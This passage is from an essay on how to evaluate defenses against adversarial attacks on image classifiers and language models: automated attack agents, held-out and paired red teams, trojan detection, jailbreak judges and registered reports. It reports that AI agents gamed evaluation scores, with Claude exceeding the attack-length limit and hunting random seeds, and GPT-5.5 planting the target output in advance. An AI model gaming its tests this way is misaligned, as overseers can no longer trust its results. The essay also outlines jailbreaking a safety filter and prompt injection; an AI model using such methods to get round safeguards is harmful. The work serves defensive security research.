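3. Confirm that the new model separates them perfectly. Every copy in the second group is then a permitted change that alters the model's answer, so a successful attack exists by construction.
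4. Run the paper's attack on the new model, starting from the original image, and record whether it succeeds.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the researchers set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If the random search does nearly as well, the test was too easy to be informative.

The original attacks failed the test for eleven of thirteen peer-reviewed defenses. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The remaining two had no known break, so they show whether the test can predict one. For the first defense, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had a mistake that let the model's behavior change during the attack. Fixing it and using more attack steps reduced the defense's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%. For the second, the original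 attack had ignored the defense's detector, and a new attack reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack itself was sound, but the authors had set it to move images away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label. On images the classifier already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the error. The test could not reveal this flaw because the test model makes no errors on its starting images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

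The test can also be too strict. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defenses still scored below the pass mark, which suggests that better attacks exist. A failing score is therefore a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but an attack that fails the test may still break a defense. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the study provides no estimate of how often a sound evaluation would fail the test.

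The method is hard to apply to language models because it samples inputs at a fixed distance from the original, and text has no agreed measure of distance. A researcher could train a model to obey a secret phrase and test whether the attack finds it, but an arbitrary phrase might be as hard to guess as a password. Even a strong attack would then fail, so the result could not be used to judge the evaluation.

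### AI agents that break defenses

Both the search tool and the planted-weakness test need an expert to adapt them to unusual defenses. AI agents could do that work if they were good enough. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this ability on image defenses. The team searched more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defenses with public code, and tried to run each one. Most did not work after a few hours of effort. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team also added 24 defenses from the literature that had been rewritten for a Google self-study course to be simple and easy to analyze.

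The agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images and must return altered images that fool the classifier. The team guides it through getting the defense running, making the defense usable for gradient attacks, trying a one-step attack to check that the gradient points in a useful direction, and extending this to a full attack with many steps. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its normal accuracy. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

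The table combines results from this first preprint and the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the machine learning conference ICML.

| Attacker | Version | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First preprint | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | ICML | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | ICML | 87% | 37% |

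The rise from 13% to 37% on real defenses overstates how much individual models improved, because the later figure combines several agents. Compared individually, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13% and Claude Opus 4 scored 30%. The first preprint is also slightly inconsistent, since one caption reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 9 of the 51 real defenses (17%), while the text reports 6.

Most of the failures came from software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defenses running in the required form, made 22 of them usable for gradient attacks, and completed a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Using such an agent as a minimum test would reward untidy code, since a defense the agent cannot run looks the same as one it cannot break. A venue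 would have to require working code and count a failed run as no result.

Even a perfect agent would probably score below 100%, because the set includes a few adversarially trained models that may keep more than half their accuracy under any known attack. The team also warns that it may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so breaking the benchmark's version of a defense does not prove that the original is broken.

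These figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no results for 2026 models. The project's public log of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

### Claudini and the minimum bar

*Claudini*, first posted in March 2026 by researchers in Tübingen and London, makes the most explicit argument for using automated attacks as a minimum test. Their agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, writes and improves the algorithm that searches for attacks, but never writes the attack text itself. It starts with a library of 33 published algorithms and their scores, which measure how close each algorithm comes to making a model produce a chosen output. In each round, the agent reads the results so far, programs a new variant,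 and runs it with a fixed amount of compute. All the algorithms need access to the model's weights.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. The team then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as successful if the filter labeled the request safe. The best earlier algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of requests. The best variants from two independent runs of 100 rounds succeeded on 75% and 80%. If the team chose those variants using the same 40 requests, as seems likely, the figures are somewhat too high, but this probably doesn't explain the gap of 13 requests between 47.5% and 80%.

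In a second experiment, the agent developed algorithms that forced three small models to output random strings. The team then used these algorithms for prompt injection on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model family that the agent had not seen. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after automated tuning. *AI Agent Research* (2026), a blog post published the day after the paper, had reported a larger margin, with the best earlier algorithm at 56%. The test was narrow because the attacker only had to make the model print one fixed word.

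The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings, and came up with little that was new. Claude's best score was much worse when it started with only GCG and internet access than when it had the full library. Late in one run, Claude also gamed the score by lengthening the attack string beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved its score on the training request but didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 gamed the score by putting the desired output into the attack string before the search began, and the researchers excluded that result.

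The team argues that any new defense should at minimum withstand automated research of this kind, and that claims made for defenses that fail this test are not credible. The argument about failure is persuasive because if an agent can break a defense by recombining public methods, a competent attacker could too. Automated research is also a better minimum test than a fixed attack program because the agent can adapt to the defense.

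Making the rule a standard is harder. The algorithms need the weights, so they cannot test a defense on a closed model. The result also depends on the agent. In the random-string experiment, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude closely, while GPT-5.5 did much worse. The paper's evidence covers one filter and one specially trained model family, and doesn't show how such agents would perform against defenses that restrict what a system can do. Someone also has to watch for gaming. A venue would need to fix the agent, its budget and its starting library, and update all three as agents improve.

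Results from 2026 models show how much the choice of attacker matters. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used sixteen agents in eight teams to search for injections that would make a model call an unrelated tool. The agents shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts, and could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios.

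When the attackers ran on any of three smaller Gemini models, the newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the first 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and the full budget of attempts in 66% (an attack success rate of 34%). A standard test with any of the weaker attackers would have made the model look almost perfectly robust. Google's researchers also ran the tests with the outside filters on all Gemini models switched off, which most independent teams probably can't do.

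### Why the image result transfers poorly to text

AutoAttack works well on images partly because finding image attacks is an easy search problem. Nasr and colleagues note that simple algorithms that need little compute break image defenses far more effectively than any person could. Elsewhere in computer security, people find most new attacks, and automated search does well only on simple problems such as guessing passwords. Attacking language models is more like the rest of computer security, since gradient methods are unreliable on them and the human contestants outperformed the automated search.

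Fixed attacks on language models also go out of date quickly. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that three well-known injection templates worked in at most 5% of cases on GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without any added defense. The researchers' hand-designed adaptive attacks did little better, at 2.1% to 5.6%. They concluded that attacks lag behind defenses and the field lacks strong attacks against the newest models. Their adaptive attack worked in 2.1% of cases on GPT-5 Mini, while the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the same undefended model. The tasks and budgets differed, but the gap shows that an attack described as adaptive is not necessarily strong.

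Outsiders can seldom run strong automated attackers. Kurakin and colleagues say that teams have kept most adaptive attack programs private because of legitimate concerns about misuse. The only reproducible open program they found, Prompt Siren, broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. A version of their own attacker broke 6 of the 80 with at most 25 queries each. Publishing a strong attacker would help people who want to misuse it, but keeping it private prevents most researchers from testing defenses with it. A trusted organization could run it for authors, although the results would be harder to check. Leaderboards that rely on human attackers can keep their attacks current, but they cost more than a program and are harder to repeat.

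### What a pass shows

A defense that fails a standard attack is broken under that attack's threat model, provided the break is real. Passing shows only that the attack found no break within its budget, but requiring a pass can still filter out many flawed defenses. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed defenses are sound and the standard attack breaks 70 of the 90 flawed ones. Thirty defenses pass, including the 10 sound ones, so if only those 30 are published, the share of published defenses that are sound rises from 10% to 33%.

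The benefit shrinks once researchers start designing defenses for the test. If they keep adjusting the 70 failing defenses until half pass, without fixing the underlying flaws, a total of 65 defenses pass and only 15% of those are sound. Researchers who try ten versions of a defense and publish the one with the best score will produce some of the same effect without cheating.

Adversarial training for image classifiers usually creates attack examples by maximizing one particular measure of the classifier's error. Yao and colleagues note that this can make a model resistant to attacks that use the same measure, but not necessarily to others. In their results, the strongest attacks used that measure less often than two alternatives. A test that used only that measure would have favored models trained against it.

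A compulsory test would also lead papers to report uninformative passes. *APEX* (2026) tested its defense for AI agents against an automated attacker called AutoDojo, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model performing the tasks. AutoDojo improved little on the original attacks, so *APEX* omitted it from the reported tests as too weak and disclosed this in an appendix. That was reasonable, but if AutoDojo had been required, the same result would have appeared as evidence of robustness.

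### Errors of automated judges

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. To score a jailbreak, researchers must judge whether the answer fulfills a harmful request, and when there are thousands of answers they usually leave this to a program. In early studies, any answer that did not begin with a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, even if it was useless or evasive.

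*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of answers that people had already labeled. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each one, agreed with the human labels most often. On the larger set of 400 answers, it was right 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. HarmBench's judge, a model trained for this purpose, was right 88.3% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, had the lowest combined score for precision and completeness.

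JailbreakBench's judge did worst on the second set, which contains 330 answers with no outright refusals. It was right 85.5% of the time, but people had labeled more than a third of its "successes" as failures. To see the effect on ASR, let p be the true share of successful attacks, r the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failures that it counts as successes. Then

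measured ASR = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Mu's figures imply that r is about 75% and f about 12% for this judge on this set. The true ASR was 22%, and the judge would have reported 26%. The error is larger at the extremes. With the same error rates, a true ASR of 2% would appear as 13% and one of 90% as 69%, so strong defenses would look weaker than they are and weak ones stronger. The first effect is probably smaller in practice, because a well-defended model mostly refuses and refusals are easier to recognize.

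Mu's results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher and cover answers from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Mu also ran five of the judges on the same language model, so the figures describe the judges' methods and may differ from those for the versions other papers used. The teams that built two of the judges, JADES and JailMeter, also made the two sets of answers. Even so, differences this large mean that two papers using different judges can report different success rates for the same answers.

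Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaks because a program can check what the model did. Kurakin and colleagues counted a success only if the model called the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. A standard test could start with prompt injection. For jailbreaks, a venue could ask authors to label a sample of answers by hand and report the judge's error rates next to the attack success rate.

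## Independent and paired attackers before publication

An automated attacker can show that a defense is weak, but a skilled person might still break a defense that withstands it. Two further proposals would have skilled people attack a defense before its paper is published. In the first, a held-out team that took no part in building the defense attacks a frozen version and reports a verdict. The authors do not see the team's methods in advance. In the second, paired attackers work with the authors, who may repair the defense after a break and have it attacked again.

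A held-out team measures how robust a defense is, while working with paired attackers mainly helps the authors make it more robust. In both cases the paper can truthfully state that outsiders attacked the defense, so readers need to know whether the outsiders attacked the published version.

### Running each design

Neither design has standard rules. The table sets out a workable version of each.

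| | Held-out attacker team | Paired attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the attackers | The venue or the funder | The authors, or the attackers volunteer |
| What they may see | Everything the threat model grants, usually the paper, code and weights of one fixed version | The same, plus the authors' explanations and each repaired version |
| When they stop | At a confirmed break, or when an agreed budget runs out | When a full round finds no break in the latest version, or the authors give up the claim |
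| Who pays | The venue, the funder or a government body | The authors' grant or employer, or nobody |
| Who gets credit | The team, in its own signed report | The attackers, in a signed section or a separate paper |
| How the result appears | Verdict, budget and attack, whether the defense passed or failed | An account of every round, including the versions that broke |

Failing to break a defense in four hours is much weaker evidence of its strength than failing in four hundred. The held-out team and the venue therefore have to agree on a stopping rule, in hours and computing power, before the work starts, and the paper has to state it. The venue must also record the defenses that the team breaks, because otherwise authors could quietly withdraw them and readers would see only the passes.

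Crediting paired attackers as co-authors of the defense paper weakens the independence that made them useful, because they then gain from a defense that looks strong. Crediting them through a separate paper avoids this, but a venue would have to be willing to publish the paper even if it reports no break.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 90 of every 100 defenses sent to a held-out team are breakable, and that the team breaks 70% of those, or 63. The other 27 pass along with the 10 sound defenses, so 27 of the 37 that pass, or 73%, are still breakable. A pass raises the chance that a defense is sound from 10% to 27%, but a reader who took it as proof of robustness would usually be wrong.

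More generally, let b be the share of defenses that are breakable, d the share of breakable defenses that a team breaks, and k the number of teams that work independently. Among the defenses that pass every team,

share still breakable = b(1 − d)^k / [ b(1 − d)^k + (1 − b) ]

A second independent team would break 70% of the 27 remaining breakable defenses. About 18 defenses would then pass, and about 8 of them (45%) would still be breakable. Getting that share below 5% would take five teams in total.

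A second team adds much less if it shares the first team's methods. Suppose that 54 of the 90 breakable defenses fall to standard techniques that every team knows, and the other 36 need an unusual idea that any one team has a 25% chance of finding. Each team still breaks 63 defenses on average (54 plus 9), a detection rate of 70%. But the second team can only find new breaks among the 27 hard cases that the first team missed, and it finds a quarter of them, or about 7.

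| Teams that found no break | Still breakable, independent teams | Still breakable, teams sharing standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 45% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 2% | 46% |

Five teams that share methods are about as good as two independent teams. In practice, attackers' methods probably overlap a lot. Carlini took part in most of the studies that broke image defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only published techniques to break all thirteen defenses they tested.

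The 90% share of breakable defenses and the 70% detection rate are assumptions. The closest thing to a base rate is the 2018 study of ICLR papers, in which two of nine defenses held. If only half of defenses were breakable, 23% of those that passed one team's testing would still be breakable. Nobody seems to have measured how often human teams detect breakable language model defenses. A venue could estimate this rate by including some defenses with known but unpublished breaks and counting how many the team finds, much as Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack with a planted weakness.

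### Government programs with separate evaluators

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) introduced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program in 2019. According to *CTI4AI* (2022), it aimed to identify vulnerabilities, work out which properties make a system robust, and encourage effective defenses. It used shared toolkits such as Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which gives developers a range of attacks to run on their own models. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) cites GARD as a step toward a system in which government acts as an "honest broker" and developers can submit tools for automatic evaluation.

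Shared toolkits make tests more uniform, but someone still has to choose and adapt the attack. There seems to be no public count of the GARD defenses that the program's evaluators broke before publication, or of those that other researchers broke afterwards. GARD therefore shows that a funder can organize such testing, but not that the testing made published claims more reliable.

Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), a program of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, left a fuller record. A trojan is a hidden behavior that someone has built into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. Research teams under contract built detectors to tell trojaned models from clean ones, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors on models that the teams could not see. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial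 Intelligence*, the program's final report, describe the procedure:

1. NIST prepared a set of models for each round, about half of them with trojans. It released some for training and kept a test set hidden. Most rounds also had a second hidden set, the holdout. Over the whole program NIST generated 19,264 models.
2. A team packaged its detector so that it could run without supervision, and uploaded it.
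3. NIST ran the detector on an isolated virtual machine with no network connection.
4. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard and sent the logs only to the team concerned.
5. The team could submit again after a waiting period.

NIST could have sent the test models to the teams, which would have been easier for researchers whose code needed supervision. But the teams could then have found the answers by examining the models by hand, and the program's goal was to develop detectors that worked automatically.

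Testing on hidden models revealed errors that testing on public ones would have missed. In the fourth round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. With only the public models, the team would have preferred one of the earlier, worse detectors. The evaluators also checked whether teams were learning about the test set through repeated submissions. In the cases they present, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout, so the teams probably were not.

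None of the detectors submitted to the third round worked well on the fourth round's models. But one team's detectors generalized better with each round, which Reese and colleagues count as a success of the program. They also found that methods that work on one kind of model, such as image classifiers, often fail on another, such as language models.

TrojAI's evaluators were independent, but they weren't attackers in the sense of this proposal. Every detector in a round faced the same collection of models, and NIST did not study a detector and then design a trojan to evade it. The evaluation was therefore static, with hidden data. Hiding the data stops authors from tuning a defense to the test, but a real attacker could still adapt to the defense.

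The program also shows how hard such testing becomes with large models. The first language model round had 12 training models, 12 test models and no holdout. With so few test models, a detector that guessed at random would get at least nine right about 7% of the time. The original scoring rule also penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams had a reason to make every prediction close to 50%. The program later switched to a measure of how well a detector separates trojaned models from clean ones.

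### Secret attacks on language models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a held-out attacker team for language models. Some of the researchers work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They used attacks from the institute that the rest of the group, the paper's "blue team", could not see.

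The defenses were eight unlearning methods, which modify a model to remove dangerous knowledge. The researchers applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions per method at different stages of training and added one model released by another team, for 65 models in total. They then measured how much each attack raised a model's score on multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge.

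They mainly asked whether anyone can predict the success of unknown attacks. They compared input attacks, which change only the text that the model reads, with tampering attacks, which change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it briefly on a few examples. The better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five published input attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the institute's secret attacks on 60. Other forms of tampering, such as deleting some of the model's weights, predicted which models the secret attacks would affect most, but less accurately than for the published attacks.

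Authors can use this as a low-effort, pessimistic substitute for a held-out team. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model and treat the result as a rough upper estimate of what unknown prompts would achieve. The five exceptions show that it isn't a true upper limit. All 65 models also come from a single base model, and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. The researchers repeated the work on nine existing models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

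The study also shows what outsiders can add by measuring more than robustness, since a ranking on robustness alone would have put a barely usable model first. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed TAR, a method meant to survive fine-tuning by an attacker. Its designers tested it with up to 26 attacks, including some added after they broke earlier versions. Che and colleagues found TAR by far the most resistant of the eight methods. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score by more than 10 percentage points. But its rating for long written answers had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often struggled to produce fluent text. Che and colleagues trained most of their TAR models themselves, so a better-tuned version might lose less quality.

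Because the institute's attacks remain private, outsiders cannot judge how strong they were. Publishing the attacks would let others check the result, but later authors could then prepare for them.

### The honeypot defense

The clearest case of pairing involves *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), which proposed planting deliberate weaknesses, or trapdoors, in an image classifier. Attack programs search for the easiest way to change the classifier's answer, so they tend to find the trapdoors. The images they produce then leave a recognizable pattern in the network's activations, and a detector flags any input that matches it. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from each of six existing attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images. The researchers also designed attacks against their own defense, and these largely failed.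 DARPA's GARD program paid for part of the work.

The security conference CCS accepted the paper for 2020. Nicholas Carlini then offered to test the defense, and Shan and colleagues gave him early access to their code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini reports that he needed two and a half hours from first opening the code to the final break. He also published a recording of his screen.

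Carlini's first attack used one formula to both fool the classifier and avoid the trapdoor pattern. It cut the detector's score, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing, to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. His second attack worked on one goal at a time, changing the image until it fooled the classifier and then working on evading the detector. This cut the score to 0.02. He also showed that an attacker could estimate the trapdoor pattern without being told it.

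Both papers confirm that Shan and colleagues changed the defense in response. The revised detector compares only a small random sample of neurons, which the defender can change at any time. In their tests on handwritten digits, sampling 5% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the attack that relied on knowing the pattern from nearly 90% to 40%. They called the results preliminary and said they had run out of time to explore the repair or stronger attacks. Carlini did not test the new version and left open whether a better attack would evade it.

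In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, refined the alternating attack and ran it on the defense by Shan and colleagues, which the paper describes as including random sampling of neurons. On small color photographs, every attack succeeded when the detector was set to flag 5% of ordinary images, compared with the 2% success rate originally reported. More than 90% succeeded even when it was set to flag half of ordinary images. Because the attackers had converted the model to different software, they sent their results to Shan and colleagues, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector. A held-out team would need a similar check, since an error in its own code could make a working defense appear broken.

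Pairing made the published paper more accurate. It includes a section on Carlini's attacks, and its conclusion acknowledges significant vulnerabilities. The abstract mentions tests against customized attacks but not that two of them broke the basic defense. Carlini arrived after acceptance, which also limited the benefit, because the reviewers had judged the paper without his results and the authors had only the weeks before the final deadline to respond.

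### Repairs fitted to one attacker

The honeypot repair reduced the success of the attacks its developers had seen, but an improved version of the same attack got past it. Athalye and colleagues' rule that a patched defense needs a new attack applies here, and the earlier example shows why the rule matters.

Suppose researchers repair all 63 broken defenses. About 6 of the repairs (a tenth) remove the underlying flaw, and the other 57 block only the attack that the researchers saw. If all 100 papers are then published without further testing, 84% of the defenses are breakable, compared with 73% of those that passed a single held-out test.

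If the paired attackers also test the repaired versions and again find 70% of the breaks, and the authors drop whatever fails, about 60 defenses remain, 73% of them breakable. Pairing has raised the number of sound defenses from 10 to 16, but a defense that passes is no more likely to be sound than before. The 70% rate is probably too high for a second round, because the authors now know the attackers' methods. If the attackers find only 30% of the breaks in the repaired versions, 80% of the published defenses are breakable.

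The obvious remedy is to combine the two designs. Paired attackers help the authors improve the defense, the authors freeze it, and a new team whose methods they haven't seen attacks the final version. In the example, if the new team found 70% of the breaks among all 100 final versions, 41 defenses would pass, and 61% of those would be breakable. With two independent held-out teams and no repairs, 45% of the defenses that passed would be breakable, but only 10 would be sound instead of 16. A venue that cares most about reliable claims might prefer the two independent teams, while a research program that wants working defenses might prefer the combined design.

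### Pairing in psychology and at AI companies

Psychologists have tried similar arrangements. In an adversarial collaboration, a format that Daniel Kahneman promoted, researchers who disagree design a study together and decide in advance how to test their rival claims, often with a neutral arbiter. In the 2020 Red Team Challenge, organizers including Daniël Lakens paid five researchers to look for errors in one psychology manuscript before its authors submitted it, and a neutral arbiter judged how serious the problems were.

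An arbiter would also be useful for defenses, to decide whether an attack stayed within the threat model or whether a repair changed the original claim. The comparison with psychology is otherwise loose. Critics of a psychology paper look for mistakes in a finished argument that they can read in full, while attackers search an enormous space of inputs, so failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists. However, people can agree more easily on whether an attack succeeded than on whether a study's design is flawed, because anyone with the system can run the attack.

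For language models, pairing has mostly happened at companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described working with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, whose testers attacked the companies' safeguards so the companies could fix them. Both accounts are self-reported, and neither measures how many flaws remained after the repairs. No academic paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a language model defense that its authors repaired with outside attackers and a new team then tested.

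### The supply of attackers

The main practical objection is that there are too few skilled attackers. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) estimates that hundreds of new defenses against adversarial images appear each year, and nothing requires anyone to test them.

The hours involved may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Carlini considered two and a half hours typical for breaking a defense. At that rate, 300 defenses would take one person 750 hours, about 19 weeks of full-time work. But his estimate is for an exceptionally experienced attacker with working code, and attackers tend to choose easy targets. AI-Guardian, for example, was chosen because a leading security venue had accepted it and the attacker thought it was obviously insecure. Language model defenses would probably take longer because searching for attacks on them is less reliable.

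Venues can reduce attackers' work by shortening the preparation, for instance by holding authors to Nasr and colleagues' advice to make their defenses easy for others to attack. Shared software also helps. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks, defenses and measures of safety and usefulness in one toolkit, in a field where researchers have proposed dozens of defenses in a few years. TrojAI's requirement that detectors run without supervision also shortened preparation, though it shifted the work to the teams that built the detectors.

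The other way is to run an automated test first and give human attackers only the defenses that survive. If the test eliminated 70 of every 100 defenses, human attackers would have 30 left to examine. The remaining flawed defenses would be harder to break, so a team that breaks 70% of an unfiltered group would break a smaller share of these. Human testing would take less effort, but each pass would be weaker evidence that a defense is sound than the first row of the table implies.

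Venues could also recruit beyond the small group that now does this work. Students carried out much of the 2021 attack on the honeypot defense, with Carlini as the only co-author from outside their university. Open calls with prizes attract many more people.

### Pressure from the sponsor

Attackers whom the authors choose and pay have reasons to go easy on the defense. They may want more work, or share a laboratory or an employer with the authors. A fixed fee that doesn't depend on the verdict removes the most direct incentive, but the authors can still decide whom to hire and which results to mention.

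The second problem can do considerable damage even if every attacker is honest. Suppose authors send their defense to three independent teams, each of which finds 70% of breaks, and report only a team that failed to break it. All three teams break a breakable defense only 34% of the time, so about 59 of the 90 breakable defenses pass, and 86% of all passing defenses are breakable. Readers couldn't detect this, because every paper would contain the same sentence about independent testing. Requiring authors to register each team before it starts would expose the practice.

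Sponsors also control how much access attackers have to the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) classifies ordinary red-teaming as possible without seeing inside the model, but lists the systematic construction of adversarial inputs under deeper access. A sponsor can therefore make a defense look stronger by giving attackers only a chat window, and a verdict is hard to interpret unless the attackers' access is reported with it.

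Companies have even more discretion, because they can publish without a venue's approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's safety framework 10% on proof that its protections are sufficient. In the framework, xAI said it "may" give vetted external red teams unredacted versions of its publications "as necessities dictate". The reviewers wanted to know when red teams take part and how xAI evaluates robustness.

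TrojAI avoided much of this. IARPA funded the program, the research teams did not choose their evaluators, and the leaderboard listed every submission, including the failures. NIST also released the testing software, so outsiders could inspect how it produced the scores. A conference could copy those rules without the rest of the program, but authors' submission fees or a public funder would have to pay for the attackers.

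## Registered reports and refutation tracks

Authors who let outsiders attack their defense risk having the paper rejected if the attack succeeds. Registered reports remove this risk because the venue decides whether to accept a paper before its results are known. Refutation tracks, conference sections for papers that correct or overturn earlier work, mostly reward outsiders.

### The two stages

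Registered reports are a stricter form of preregistration, in which researchers post a time-stamped plan online before they start a study. Nobody has to review an ordinary preregistered plan, whereas a registered report goes through peer review and the venue commits to publishing the outcome. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) date the proposal to 2012, although a parapsychology journal tried something very similar in the 1970s. The process has five steps:

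1. The authors submit a Stage 1 report, which sets out their question, their reasons for expecting a particular answer, and the full method.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it. They may ask for changes, and the plan can go back and forth several times.
3. The venue accepts the paper in principle. It promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the authors follow the plan.
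4. The authors run the experiment and record anything they did differently.
5. At Stage 2, reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, explained any changes and drew conclusions that fit the results. They cannot reject the paper because the results are disappointing.

If a thorough attack would break a defense with 80% probability and a half-hearted attack with 10% probability, and venues publish only unbroken defenses, a thorough attack cuts the authors' chance of publishing from 90% to 20%. With acceptance in principle, they can publish whether or not the defense breaks. They still have some reason to run a half-hearted attack, because thorough attacks take longer and working defenses attract more attention than broken ones.

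Early review can also save money, because reviewers may correct a flawed design before the authors pay for an expensive experiment (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021, *Preregistering NLP research*). Reviewers of an ordinary defense paper can point out that the attack was too weak only after the authors have finished the work.

### A worked example

Imagine a defense for an assistant that reads email. A small model converts each message into a form with fixed fields, such as the sender, dates and sums of money, and the assistant sees only the form. The designers expect hidden instructions to get lost in the conversion. They claim that an attacker who knows the design can make the assistant take an action the user did not request in fewer than 10% of scenarios. Their Stage 1 report could commit them to the following:

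| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker writes one email, has the defense's code and weights, and wants the assistant to call a tool the user did not ask for |
| Attackers | Three named people who did not build the defense, plus an automated search |
| Budget | 40 hours per person, and 800 search queries per scenario |
| Stopping rule | Work continues until the budget runs out, even after early successes, so that the authors can report how badly the defense fails |
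| Usefulness cost | The assistant must complete at least 90% as many ordinary tasks as it does without the defense |
| Success threshold | The claim holds if at least one attempt succeeds in no more than 4 of 100 scenarios |
| Check on the attack | With the same budget, the attackers must succeed in at least 70 of the 100 scenarios when the defense is off |

The limit of four scenarios allows for luck in choosing the scenarios. If attackers could succeed in 10% of all scenarios of this kind, they would succeed in four or fewer out of 100 only about 2% of the time. The calculation does not cover attacks the team never thought of.

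The authors also have to decide in advance whether to count scenarios or attempts, because the attack success rate (ASR) can be ten times higher when they count scenarios. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe a similar problem in earlier work on predicting how often people share a social media post. On the same data, a model was nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least ten shares, but explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares.

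Each possible result leads to a different paper:

| Result | What the authors publish |
|---|---|
| At most 4 scenarios broken, usefulness kept | The defense held against these attackers, with this budget and threat model |
| At most 4 scenarios broken, usefulness lost | The defense blocks the attacks but makes the assistant too much worse at its job |
| 5 or more scenarios broken | The claim failed. The authors report how the attack works, how often it succeeds and how much protection remains |
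| Fewer than 70 scenarios broken with the defense off | No verdict, because the attack was too weak to test the defense |

Under ordinary review, most of the published papers would probably report that the defense held, and some of those would belong in the last row. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack would have failed this check and the search attack would have passed.

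Authors whose defense fails will want to repair it. The venue would then have to approve an amended plan, with a new budget for attacking the repaired version. Otherwise authors could use the guaranteed publication for an untested repair.

### Registering an attack in advance

Nobody can write down an adaptive attack in advance, because each step depends on what the attackers have just learned. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who say that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. A plan that listed every attack would make the evaluation static and add paperwork.

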